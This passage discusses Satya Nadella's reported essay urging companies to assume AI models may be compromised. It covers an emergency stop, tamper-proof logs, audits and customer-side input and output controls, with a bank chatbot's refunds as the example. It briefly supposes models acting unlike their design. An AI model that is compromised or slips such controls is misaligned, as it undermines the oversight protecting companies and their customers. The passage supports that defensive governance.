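*Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the essay's seven rules as "Trust the model the least". The rules include a way to stop a model in an emergency. Free Press Journal's *'Assume AI Models Are Compromised'* also lists tamper-proof logs, independent audits and the disclosure of security failures.

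The two documents are compatible. The code describes how Microsoft's own models should behave, and the essay describes what a company should do in case a model from any developer behaves differently. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the essay's argument, because it sells cloud and security products that companies could use to build external controls.

Microsoft already combines the two in some of its products. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes layers of training, testing and filters for its image models, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2. Microsoft also expects customers to add their own layer. Its *AI Code of Conduct*, which is part of its customer terms and separate from the September draft, requires them to put "strong technical controls on inputs and outputs". This requirement also covers their applications' decisions and actions, so a bank that builds its chatbot on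 Microsoft's AI services has to control the refunds the chatbot issues as well as the text it writes.
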